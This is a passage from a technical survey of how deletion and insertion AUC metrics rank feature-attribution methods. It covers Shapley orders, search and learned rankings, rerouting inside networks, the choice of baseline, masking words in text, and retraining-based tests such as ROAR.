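Their experiments support this. They used six attribution methods to explain a neural network's price predictions for 391 houses in Bangalore, each described by 38 features. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, had the best average insertion area, 0.63, compared with 0.57 for integrated gradients and −0.02 for a random order. On deletion, it tied with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another fast gradient-based method, at about 0.42. For 2,000 of the particle collisions, each with 16 features, they computed the Shapley values exactly, using all 65,536 coalitions and choosing each baseline from among similar collisions. The Shapley order came first on both metrics, though integrated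 gradients was within 3%. Shapley orders thus matched or beat the orders from other common methods, but the experiments did not compare them with the best possible order.

### Models with the same Shapley values and different best orders

In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general negative result about insertion AUC, which they call inclusion AUC. They divide all the possible orders of three or more players into two or more groups. For any game and any one of these groups, they show that some other game has the same Shapley values but has all of its best orders in that group.

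An additive model in which features 1, 2 and 3 always contribute 2.25, 1.25 and 1 has the same Shapley values as the model in the three-feature example, but its best insertion order is 1, 2, 3, with a sum of 10.25 against 10 for the order 1, 3, 2. From the Shapley values alone, one cannot tell which model they came from or which order is better.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the linearity axiom. Because the Shapley value is linear, adding a game whose Shapley values are all zero leaves the original Shapley values unchanged, even if it completely changes which order is best. There are many such games, since the Shapley value reduces 2ⁿ coalition values to n numbers. The theorem does not limit the size of the added game. It proves that misleading cases exist but does not show how often they occur in trained models.

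Linearity can fail badly, as an example with four players shows. Li and colleagues used random search to find two games, A and B, and added them together.

| Game | Shapley order | Insertion sum of that order | Highest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| A + B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 |

The Shapley order is the best order for each game separately but the worst of all 24 for their sum. The same would happen with a model that averages the outputs of two smaller models, because the average is half the sum and halving every score doesn't change the order. If we explained the smaller models separately and averaged the explanations, as the linearity axiom permits, we would combine the best ranking for each into the worst ranking for the averaged model. These games are extreme, though, since in the combined game player 1 scores −5 alone, 10 with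 player 3, and −16 with player 4.

The paper also explains why Shapley orders usually do well. Under a particular weighting of the squared errors, the additive model that best fits the coalition values has contributions equal to the Shapley values, up to a constant. Sorting features by their Shapley values therefore gives the best order for this additive model. That order is also good for the real model if the approximation is close, but it can be poor if features interact strongly.

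Li and colleagues therefore tried other ways of fitting the additive model. Squaring the errors gives a linear method. Raising them to another power, such as 5, gives a nonlinear method that puts more weight on the largest errors. In tests on tree-based models for 12 tabular datasets, the version with power 5 had a higher insertion AUC than all 11 linear methods, including the Shapley value, on eight datasets, but no method was best on all 12. The gains ranged from negligible (31.67 against 31.64 on one dataset) to large (2.48 against 1.85 on another).

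### Searching for the best order

Another approach is to search for a good order directly. A greedy search first inserts the feature that raises the score most, then the feature that raises it most with the first already inserted, and so on. In the three-feature example, it finds the best insertion order, 1, 3, 2.

Greedy search can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose features 1 and 2 add nothing alone but 4 points together, and feature 3 always adds 1. Greedy search starts with feature 3, because no other feature raises the score alone, and ends with an insertion sum of 7 (1 + 1 + 5). The order 1, 2, 3 has a sum of 9 (0 + 4 + 5). Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that the best set of k regions need not be the first k in a greedy ranking.

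Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value on some problems with diminishing returns, where a feature never adds more to a set than to a smaller set inside it. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee doesn't apply to the usual objective in image attribution, which rewards a set of regions both for producing the prediction when present and for destroying it when absent. Under this objective, the value of any set plus the value of everything outside it always equals the same constant. If the objective had diminishing returns, it would therefore also have increasing returns, and only an additive objective satisfies both. Greedy search may still work well in practice for other reasons.

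Greedy search is also slow because it has to score all the remaining regions again after each choice. For an image divided into 50 regions, it scores 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 candidate sets, and each may need two model runs because the objective covers both keeping the set and removing it.

PhaseWin, the paper's faster algorithm, works in phases:

1. Score all the remaining regions once and accept the best one.
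2. Compare the others with it. Strong candidates go into a pool, very weak ones drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase.
3. Re-score only the leading candidates in the pool, within a window of 16 when there are 50 regions, and accept those that still add enough.
4. Start a new phase when the gains in the pool fall too far below those of the regions already accepted.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues tested PhaseWin on three ImageNet classifiers. For each, they explained correct predictions, wrong predictions, and the true class the model had missed. Across these nine settings, PhaseWin reached 92.5% of greedy search's average insertion AUC with 55% of the model runs. The next table shows the results for correct predictions by CLIP ViT-L/14.

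| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |

PhaseWin lost the most insertion AUC on the classes that the models had missed, where it kept about 87% of greedy search's score. It reduced the number of runs more in object detection. On the COCO dataset, with 50 regions, it needed 537 runs instead of 2,549, and insertion AUC fell from 0.520 to 0.479.

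Both search methods beat RISE by a large margin partly because they choose regions using the quantities that deletion and insertion measure. RISE instead estimates the importance of pixels from random masks, without optimizing for either score. The result shows that there are orders with much better scores than the ones RISE finds, but it is weaker evidence that the search methods explain the model more accurately.

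### Training a network to produce the order

A search has to start again for every image. Two methods from 2026 instead train a second network to rank the features in one step, using the deletion and insertion scores as the training goal.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduces the first, Ra-NEM. Insertion AUC is the model's score with only the top k features present, averaged over k. Ra-NEM therefore trains a network to rank pixels by repeatedly choosing a random k, keeping the network's top k pixels and adjusting its ranking to raise the model's score.

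A single ranking can be the best at every k only if the best sets are nested, meaning that the best pair contains the best single feature, and so on. The best sets are nested in the three-feature example, where they are {1}, then {1, 3}, then all three. They are not nested in the example where greedy search fails, because the best single feature is 3 but the best pair is {1, 2}. The best order for insertion is then a compromise between different values of k. Møller and colleagues concede that nesting is arguably unrealistic for many models, but their method doesn't need it. They add that any explanation given as a single heat map implicitly assumes nesting.

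Computing the whole curve for every training image would take too long, so Ra-NEM estimates the area from a random sample of values of k. Møller and colleagues prove a bound on the error. For scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate from m sampled points is off by more than t is at most

2 × exp(−2mt² / (1 − f))

where f = (m − 1)/d and d is the number of features. By this bound, 185 points are enough to come within 0.1 of the true area with 95% probability, even if the full curve has 50,176 points. Ra-NEM samples only six values of k per image in each training step. That says little about any one image, but the estimates are correct on average, so their errors tend to cancel out over many images.

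The paper defines deletion differently from the standard metric. Its formula removes the least important features first and plots one minus the score, so with a single baseline, deletion AUC is always one minus insertion AUC. The same ranking is therefore best for both by definition, which is not true of standard deletion.

Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, using insertion AUC minus deletion AUC. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, and was about 3,000 times faster. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. According to the paper, this is probably because a trained network has to predict a good ranking for a new image without testing it on the model, and sometimes highlights the wrong area. On the ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from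 0.199 to 0.063 when blur replaced zeros as the baseline.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar network, called AHA, on both metrics at once. Sorting makes training difficult because a small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. AHA instead uses a soft ordering, in which each region partly occupies several ranks. The deletion and insertion scores then change smoothly, so the network can learn from their gradients.

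Optimising the scores pixel by pixel could let the network learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses in the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues therefore rank square regions of a grid during training, randomly varying the grid's position and its size, from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28. They also penalise isolated bright spots in the heat map.

On 50,000 ImageNet images and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, AHA had an average deletion AUC of 0.138 and an insertion AUC of 0.611. The strongest competing method, TIS, which removes groups of image patches and observes the effect, scored 0.142 and 0.638. AHA took 0.016 seconds per image, and TIS took 1.17 seconds. AHA can also adjust its network to each image. Three adjustment steps improved its scores to 0.122 and 0.649 and raised the time to 0.55 seconds.

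AHA had mixed results on a metric it was not trained on, which measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the heat map dims the unimportant parts of the image. With the three extra steps, confidence fell by 12.5% for AHA and 11.2% for TIS on ViT-B/16, but by 7.8% for AHA and 9.7% for TIS on a second transformer. Schinagl and colleagues themselves call deletion and insertion proxies for the quality of an explanation.

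### What happens inside the network

A model can make the right prediction from a set of pixels for reasons unrelated to its prediction on the original image. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. To test for it, they built EQO, an attribution method that only maximises the insertion curve. EQO optimises five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, and averages them into one heat map.

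EQO had the highest insertion AUC on both image datasets and both classifiers in the main comparison. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it reached 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. However, its heat maps were scattered fragments, and its deletion AUC was the worst or tied for the worst in every case. An order chosen only for insertion did not start with the pixels whose removal would destroy the prediction.

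Zhang and McMillan then examined the classifier's internal features, or channels, in the last block before the output. For each original image, they switched off channels one by one, always choosing the one that lowered the predicted class's probability most, until the probability had fallen by half. They kept these channels, which had supported the original prediction, switched off while they reran the insertion test, and recorded what share of the insertion AUC remained.

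If a heat map's pixels work through the same channels as the original image, switching off those channels should remove most of the score. On ResNet50, between 34% and 46% of the score remained for existing methods, compared with 82% for EQO. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 left about 99% of the score for every method, so the loss depends on which channels are off and not on how many.

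Another test used EQO to try to produce each of the other classes from a completely black image. It succeeded for 97% of the classes on ResNet50, and for between 93% and 100% across the six networks tested. The black image contains no evidence for any class, but the baseline was a different colour, so the mask could create a pattern by keeping some areas black and replacing others with the baseline. A mask optimised on a real photograph can add evidence in the same way.

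To limit this, Zhang and McMillan developed ClipGrad, a filter that blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. A looser version only stops inactive units from becoming more active. The table gives the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, alongside those for RISE and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network.

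| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Share of insertion AUC surviving | Classes produced from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% | not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% | not tested |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 97.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.1% |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.1% |

With the strict filter, EQO's lead over the best existing method fell from 0.283 to 0.024, and on VGG16 it fell from 0.242 to 0.025. Most of the extra insertion score therefore seems to have come from rerouting. The exact share is uncertain because the filter may have blocked some legitimate improvements.

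A high insertion score shows that the chosen pixels are enough to produce the prediction when the baseline fills the rest of the image, but not that the model relied on those pixels, or used them in the same way, when it saw the whole image. The risk of a misleading score is greatest for methods that optimise the score and can choose every pixel freely. PhaseWin can only reorder 50 regions, so it is much less able to draw patterns, and AHA's changing grids restrict it in a similar way during training. Zhang and McMillan didn't test PhaseWin, AHA or Ra-NEM, so it is unknown how much of these methods' scores depends on rerouting.

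The internal test also has limits, because switching off channels can put a network into an unnatural state and no particular surviving share separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. On a vision transformer, where the test masks image patches instead of channels, it did not single out EQO, which kept 45% of its score, against 47% for the established method AttnLRP. The black-image test still exposed EQO on that network, with a success rate of 99.5%. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated rerouting only with zero, blurred and solid-colour baselines, and suggest that more natural replacements for the missing pixels may reduce it.

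## How the choice of baseline changes the ranking of methods

Changing the values that replace removed features changes the score of almost every coalition. It can therefore change which feature order has the best deletion or insertion AUC, and it also affects comparisons of attribution methods. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compares three methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Saliency uses the model's gradient as the attribution, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction backwards through the network, dividing it among the features.

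| Method | Noise baseline | Blur baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP ranked last with a noise baseline and first with a blur baseline. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) had already described conflicting rankings from different ways of testing attributions by changing pixels.

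### What each baseline leaves behind

An ideal baseline would erase the information in the removed features while keeping the input similar to the model's training data. Common image baselines fall short of this in different ways.

| Baseline | What fills the removed region | What remains or appears |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Black | Sharp edges and the outline of the region |
| Mean | The average colour of the dataset or of the image | Edges, and sometimes the image's overall colour |
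| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | Rough shapes and colours |
| Noise | Random values | A texture that is rare in photographs |
| Shuffling | The image's own pixels in random order | Its colours, and the rough layout if the shuffling is local |
| Resampling | Pixels from another training image | Natural content that belongs to something else |
| Inpainting | New content that fits the surroundings | A natural-looking image, possibly with the removed evidence restored |

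Even a baseline of zero can mean two different colours. Many image classifiers subtract the average colour from every image before processing it. Setting pixels to zero before this step makes them black, while setting them to zero afterwards gives them the average colour. Black is a poor choice for MNIST, where the digits are white on a black background. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that replacing background pixels with zeros might not change the model's output, however important those pixels are.

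A baseline that looks empty to people may still carry information for the model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a ResNet50 classifier images containing only the baseline. The classifier confidently predicted particular classes for several of the eight baselines they tried, though it should have found all classes about equally likely if those baselines carried no information.

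### A linear model with two baselines

Changing the baseline can change which deletion order gives the best AUC, even for a linear model. Suppose the model's score is 2a + b and the input is a = 1 and b = 3, so the full score is 5. The table shows the deletion curves for two baselines. As before, the AUC is the sum of the trapezoid areas divided by the product of the number of rounds and the full score.

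| Baseline (a, b) | Removed first | Start | After one removal | After both | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.55 |
| (0, 0) | b | 5 | 2 | 0 | **0.45** |
| (0, 2.5) | a | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | **0.675** |
| (0, 2.5) | b | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.825 |

In a linear model, removing a feature lowers the score by its weight times the difference between its real value and its baseline value. Removing a lowers the score by 2 points with either baseline. Removing b lowers it by 3 points with a baseline of (0, 0), so it is better to remove b first, but by only half a point with (0, 2.5), so it is better to remove a first. The best order changes when b's baseline value passes 1.

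Both baselines can be sensible. If 2.5 is the average value of b in the data, the second baseline measures the effect of b being slightly higher than usual, while the first measures the effect of b being 3 instead of nothing.

The choice of baseline also determines which attribution method scores better. Saliency gives the weights, 2 and 1, so it ranks a first. Gradient × input multiplies each weight by the feature's value, giving 2 and 3, so it ranks b first. Gradient × input therefore has the better deletion AUC with the first baseline, and saliency does with the second.

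Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. With a zero baseline, gradient × input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) all produce the best order. They conclude that saliency is best when the baseline adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it.

The second result has the wrong sign. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so it raises the score for any feature with a positive weight. In the example, adding noise to a raises the score by 1 point on average, and adding it to b raises the score by half a point. The deletion area is therefore lowest when b, the feature with the smaller weight, comes first, which is the reverse of the saliency order. The broader conclusion still holds, because with added noise the best order depends only on the features' weights, not on their values. If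 b were 1 instead of 3, removing a first would be best with a zero baseline, but removing b first would still be best with added noise.

### Eleven baselines on image classifiers

Picard and colleagues then measured the effect on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They tested more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 images for the deletion test. Their 11 baselines included constant colours, two kinds of noise, and pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area. Two others altered the image's Fourier representation, which describes it as a sum of waves. One scrambled the strengths of the waves and the other their positions.

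The deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. On a vision transformer, with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was less stable than on ResNet50.

The stability of insertion is surprising, because in a linear model insertion depends on the baseline as much as deletion does. To investigate, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was to the model, using the distance between its internal representation and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

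This follows from the shape of the curves. The deletion curve accumulates most of its area while the image is almost intact. In insertion, a good attribution raises the score early, when the baseline still covers most of the image. Picard and colleagues suspect that insertion favours methods that make the image recognisable again in the fewest steps, and that these are mostly the same methods whatever the baseline. A stable insertion ranking might therefore reflect how the model responds to strange images more than how it responded to the original.

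They also measured how much information each baseline removed by how far the model's logits shrank as the baseline covered more of the image. The baselines that removed the most information also produced the most unusual images, and no existing baseline did well at both removing information and keeping images realistic.

Their solution is a baseline made for each model. An optimiser keeps the Fourier amplitudes at their average over the dataset's images and adjusts only the phases, until the activations in the model's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer then receives almost no information. The resulting images differ widely between models, so an image that is neutral for one may not be neutral for another.

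This baseline removed information more efficiently than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. But the comparison favours it because both measures are based on the model's activations, which the optimiser sets to nearly zero by design. The optimiser may also fail to find the best image. More importantly, Picard and colleagues did not test whether the new baseline makes the rankings of attribution methods more stable or more accurate.

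### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that neither deletion nor insertion ranked attribution methods consistently. They tested both metrics on 100 ImageNet images in 40 set-ups, which combined five baselines, four numbers of image patches (from 25 to 5,000) and two versions of ResNet50. Deletion produced 17 different rankings of the same methods, and insertion produced 23. The table shows the order of three of the methods, best first, with two of the baselines.

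| Metric | Patches from training images | Inpainting by a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Insertion | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated gradients ranked either first or last. Deletion with one baseline gave the same ranking as insertion with the other. Blücher and colleagues explain this pattern using the score of a random order.

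Suppose removing patches at random gives an area under the curve of 0.1 because the baseline quickly makes the image unrecognisable. Even a perfect attribution can lower this area by only 0.1 in deletion, since it cannot fall below zero, but can raise it by up to 0.9 in insertion. The methods therefore have much less room to differ in deletion than in insertion. The reverse is true for a baseline that degrades the image slowly and gives a random-order area of 0.9. In the experiments, the gap between methods rose with the random-order area in deletion (a correlation of 0.88) and fell with it in insertion (−0.92).

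This may also help explain Picard and colleagues' results. Many of their baselines, such as noise and shuffled pixels, damage an image severely. If the random-order area is low for these baselines, small changes could easily reorder the methods in deletion, while the larger gaps between methods in insertion would keep that ranking stable. That would be a simpler explanation than a shared tendency to restore recognisable images, although both could be true.

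Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting deletion AUC from insertion AUC and call the difference the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). This is the same as the area between perturbation curves that Samek and colleagues suggested in 2015. The random-order area cancels out, so the maximum gain no longer depends on it. SRG produced only 7 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Its scores were also more consistent across set-ups. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 for deletion and 0.013 for insertion, both measured relative to a random order.

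Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines and found that the SRG ranking still depended on the baseline. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues found more stable rankings because the earlier study used few baselines that remove a lot of information. With more methods, there are also more pairs that can swap places.

Subtracting deletion AUC from insertion AUC, as SRG does, only partly removes the effect of the baseline. In the linear example, the order that puts b first has an SRG of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 with a baseline of (0, 0) and 0.675 − 0.825 = −0.15 with (0, 2.5). The signs are reversed for the opposite order, so the better-scoring order changes with the baseline, as it also does under insertion AUC and deletion AUC alone. SRG corrects for a baseline that makes all methods look better or worse, but not for one that changes how much each feature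 contributes.

A combined score can still rank methods the same way across baselines when their scores are far apart. Møller and colleagues calculated insertion AUC minus deletion AUC on a ConvNeXt classifier, using noise, zeros and blur as baselines. Their own method, Ra-NEM, came first with all three, followed by RISE and then integrated gradients. However, they had trained Ra-NEM on all three baselines, which probably helped it do well with each.

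Using the same baseline for the attribution and the test can also raise a method's score. Blücher and colleagues tested Shapley values on ResNet50, with a simple inpainting algorithm as the baseline for SRG. Shapley values calculated with the same algorithm scored 0.47, and those calculated with the mean colour scored 0.40. Both scores were higher than the 0.35 reached by LRP, the best of the methods that score individual pixels.

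### The dispute over inpainting

Blücher and colleagues regard inpainting by a diffusion model as the most reliable baseline they tested, because the classifier could still recognise the original class after many random patches had been inpainted. They also compared inpainting with leaving patches out completely, which a vision transformer can do. The transformer's predictions fell at a similar rate in both cases, and its internal activations were similar too.

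Picard and colleagues argue that inpainting can restore the evidence that the test should remove. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so deletion removes it, but the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the surrounding winter scene. The score barely falls, and the faithful attribution appears to be wrong. In another of their examples, inpainting produced nearly the same image from a random mask and a structured one, so the two attributions would get similar deletion scores.

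A high score after inpainting may therefore mean either that the image still looks natural to the classifier or that the inpainting model has restored the evidence. The comparison with the transformer suggests that restored evidence was not a large problem for random patches on average. The comparison is weaker evidence about deletion tests, because they remove the most important patches first and are most misleading when those patches are easy to guess from the rest of the image.

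### Finding the best order for each baseline

Most studies of baselines compare the scores of existing attribution methods, so their conclusions depend on which methods they include. In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) deleted single pixels and found that the scores of saliency and integrated gradients changed completely between baselines. The score of Grad-CAM, which produces smooth heat maps, changed much less between zeros and blur. Someone who tested only Grad-CAM could conclude that the baseline hardly matters.

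Their method, TRACE, avoids this by searching for the order with the best score. It uses simulated annealing:

1. Start with some order of the image patches.
2. Swap two patches and calculate the new score.
3. Keep the swap if the score improves. If it gets worse, sometimes keep it anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.
4. Repeat for 5,000 steps.

Accepting some bad swaps early helps the search escape orders that no single swap can improve. To check how close the result was to the optimum, Wang and Wang divided images into 16 patches and tried every possible set of patches of each size. No order can beat the sum of the best scores at each size, and even the best order may not reach it, because the sets in an order are nested and the best sets need not be. TRACE came so close to this limit that the gap was barely visible.

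With 49 patches and a ResNet-18 classifier, TRACE's combined score (insertion minus deletion) ranged from 31.7 to 33.8 across three baselines: zeros, mean colour and blur. The best existing method scored between 16.2 and 17.4, about half as much. Because the best achievable score hardly changed, Wang and Wang conclude that the effect of the baseline can be negligible when a test removes large patches instead of pixels.

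Wang and Wang support this with a test that removes random patches between 1 and 32 pixels wide. When the patches were replaced with zeros, removing the same share of the image in smaller patches lowered the model's score faster, which they attribute to the image becoming more unnatural. When the patches were blurred instead, the score fell more slowly, possibly because some of the information remained. The difference between the two baselines shrank as the patches grew. Because the baselines have opposite weaknesses, with zeros making the image unnatural and blur leaving information behind, they take the smaller difference as a sign that large patches reduce both problems.

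The ranking of methods can change with the baseline even when the best score is stable. On ResNet-18, all eight existing methods kept the same order with all three baselines. But on AlexNet, an older classifier, information bottleneck attribution came first and RISE fifth with one baseline, while RISE came first and information bottleneck attribution fifth with the other two. This happened even though the AlexNet images had the same large patches and the score combined insertion and deletion. Large patches reduce the effect of the baseline but don't remove it, and they make the test coarser.

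Wang and Wang prefer insertion to deletion, while Picard and colleagues have more confidence in deletion. They differ because they look at separate problems. Deletion rewards any order that makes the score fall quickly, and making the image unnatural early is one way to do that. TRACE's best deletion orders became noisy as the patches shrank, which suggests that they exploited this weakness. Once the score has fallen, the unnatural images add little to the area, so most of the area still comes from nearly intact images, as Picard and colleagues found. Deletion AUC can therefore come mostly from natural images and still reward an order that quickly makes the image unnatural.

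### Averaging over many settings

Since nobody knows the right baseline, a researcher can choose one that favours a particular method. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested this with 18 settings, combining three baselines, three patch sizes, and attributions with or without normalisation. On chest X-rays, they could make any of three methods come first by choosing the setting. On ImageNet, saliency came first in every setting, although its lead was very small in some.

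They recommend ranking the methods in every setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to select a favourable result, but it takes many more model runs, and someone still has to decide which settings to include. The average can also hide how much a method's rank depends on the setting. Across all datasets, LRP and Kernel SHAP had similar average ranks (0.29 and 0.31, on a scale where lower is better), but the standard deviation was 0.14 for LRP and 0.31 for Kernel SHAP.

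### Removing words from text

Baselines for text include deleting a word, replacing it with a special mask symbol, setting its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) to zero, and using a substitute suggested by another language model. Deleting a word moves later words forward and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "not" disappears from "not good". A mask symbol keeps the other words in place, but it is unfamiliar to models trained without it. Zeroing an embedding also keeps the positions, but no real word has an embedding of zero.

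Some metrics remove words at random, with probabilities based on the attribution, to make the changes less abrupt. Zhao and Aletras introduced two such metrics in 2023, soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, and Zhao and Shan applied them to text-generating language models in 2024. If a word has an attribution score of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding with a probability of 80% and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test removes the word with a probability of 80%. Each test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word move from their original values, relative to the change when all the embeddings are zero.

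In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this approach. An attribution with higher scores overall keeps more words in the sufficiency test, so the prediction changes less, even if the attribution picked the wrong words. They showed this with film reviews and the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The table includes their own attribution method (Grad-ELLM) and value zeroing, which measures the effect of setting each word's internal representation to zero.

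| Attribution | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison because they kept four to ten times as many words. Their advantage was much less clear for soft comprehensiveness, where they got 0.005 and the established methods got between 0.004 and 0.006.

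Huang and Chan correct for this by making every attribution keep the same expected share of words, π. They raise all the scores in an attribution to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π. For example, suppose one attribution gives three words scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first keeps 42% of the words on average and the second keeps 60%. With a target of 60%, the first needs α = 0.5. Taking the square root of each score gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so the two attributions now get the same result. The transformation never changes how the words are ranked, but the metric still depends on the relative sizes of the scores, unlike deletion and insertion AUC.

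Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaged the results of 15 random masks at each value, and calculated the area under the curve. They tested nine attributions this way, including random scores, on two language models and five datasets. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should.

The results for comprehensiveness were less convincing. Random scores still beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but on one of them only because of a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values were several times larger than elsewhere. Without that dataset, three other methods would have had a higher average. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need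 a lot of context or because the attributions rank the top words badly.

The ranking also depends on whether the model recalculates its attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others, after a word is removed. Language models normally do, but Huang and Chan also ran a version that kept the attention from the original text, so that only the content of the removed words was missing. In that version, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of the nine attributions on comprehensiveness for Llama. Keeping the attention fixed measures a word's contribution to the original calculation, while recalculating it also includes how the model adjusts to the word's removal. Both versions still set embeddings to zero, so controlling the number of removed words does not make the altered text more natural.

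## Unnatural inputs and the attempts to avoid them

Removing a feature can lower a model's score because the feature carried information the model needed, or because the altered input is out of distribution and the model responds to it erratically. Deletion and insertion AUC use only the score, so neither metric separates the two causes. The problem is especially serious for insertion AUC, since Picard and colleagues traced 80% of its score to out-of-distribution images.

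The cause matters because it can determine which attribution should get the better result. Suppose that in the three-feature example, the score for {1, 2} is 1.5 instead of 3.5. The deletion AUC for the order 3, 1, 2 then falls from 0.574 to 0.426, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.463 for the order 1, 2, 3. This result is right if the model needs feature 3 to use the other two properly. But if the score is lower only because the value that replaced feature 3 made the input unnatural, the test favors an order that starts with the least important feature.

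Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, a ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the original network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

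### Retraining on masked data

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute the attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, such as the top 10% or 90%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better.

They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, which covered both tests, 18 rankings, three original datasets and five shares of pixels. The table shows some of the ImageNet results. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those copies' gradients.

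| Ranking | Accuracy without the top 90% (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

Under ROAR, the gradient and integrated gradients did worse than random, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. The opposite test almost reversed this order. Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR because it separated the methods more clearly, but a wide gap between methods doesn't show that the ranking is right.

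ROAR also measures a different model from the one the attribution explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. A result with no drop is harder to interpret. Suppose a table has two identical columns and the original model uses only the first. A faithful attribution ranks the first column highest, so ROAR removes it. The new model then learns to use the second column, its accuracy stays the same, and the faithful attribution scores badly.

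### Masks that reveal the label

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest removes the object but leaves a hole in its place, and a retrained network can use the position of the hole to classify the image perfectly.

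They express this in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an altered image x′, a class C and a mask M,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

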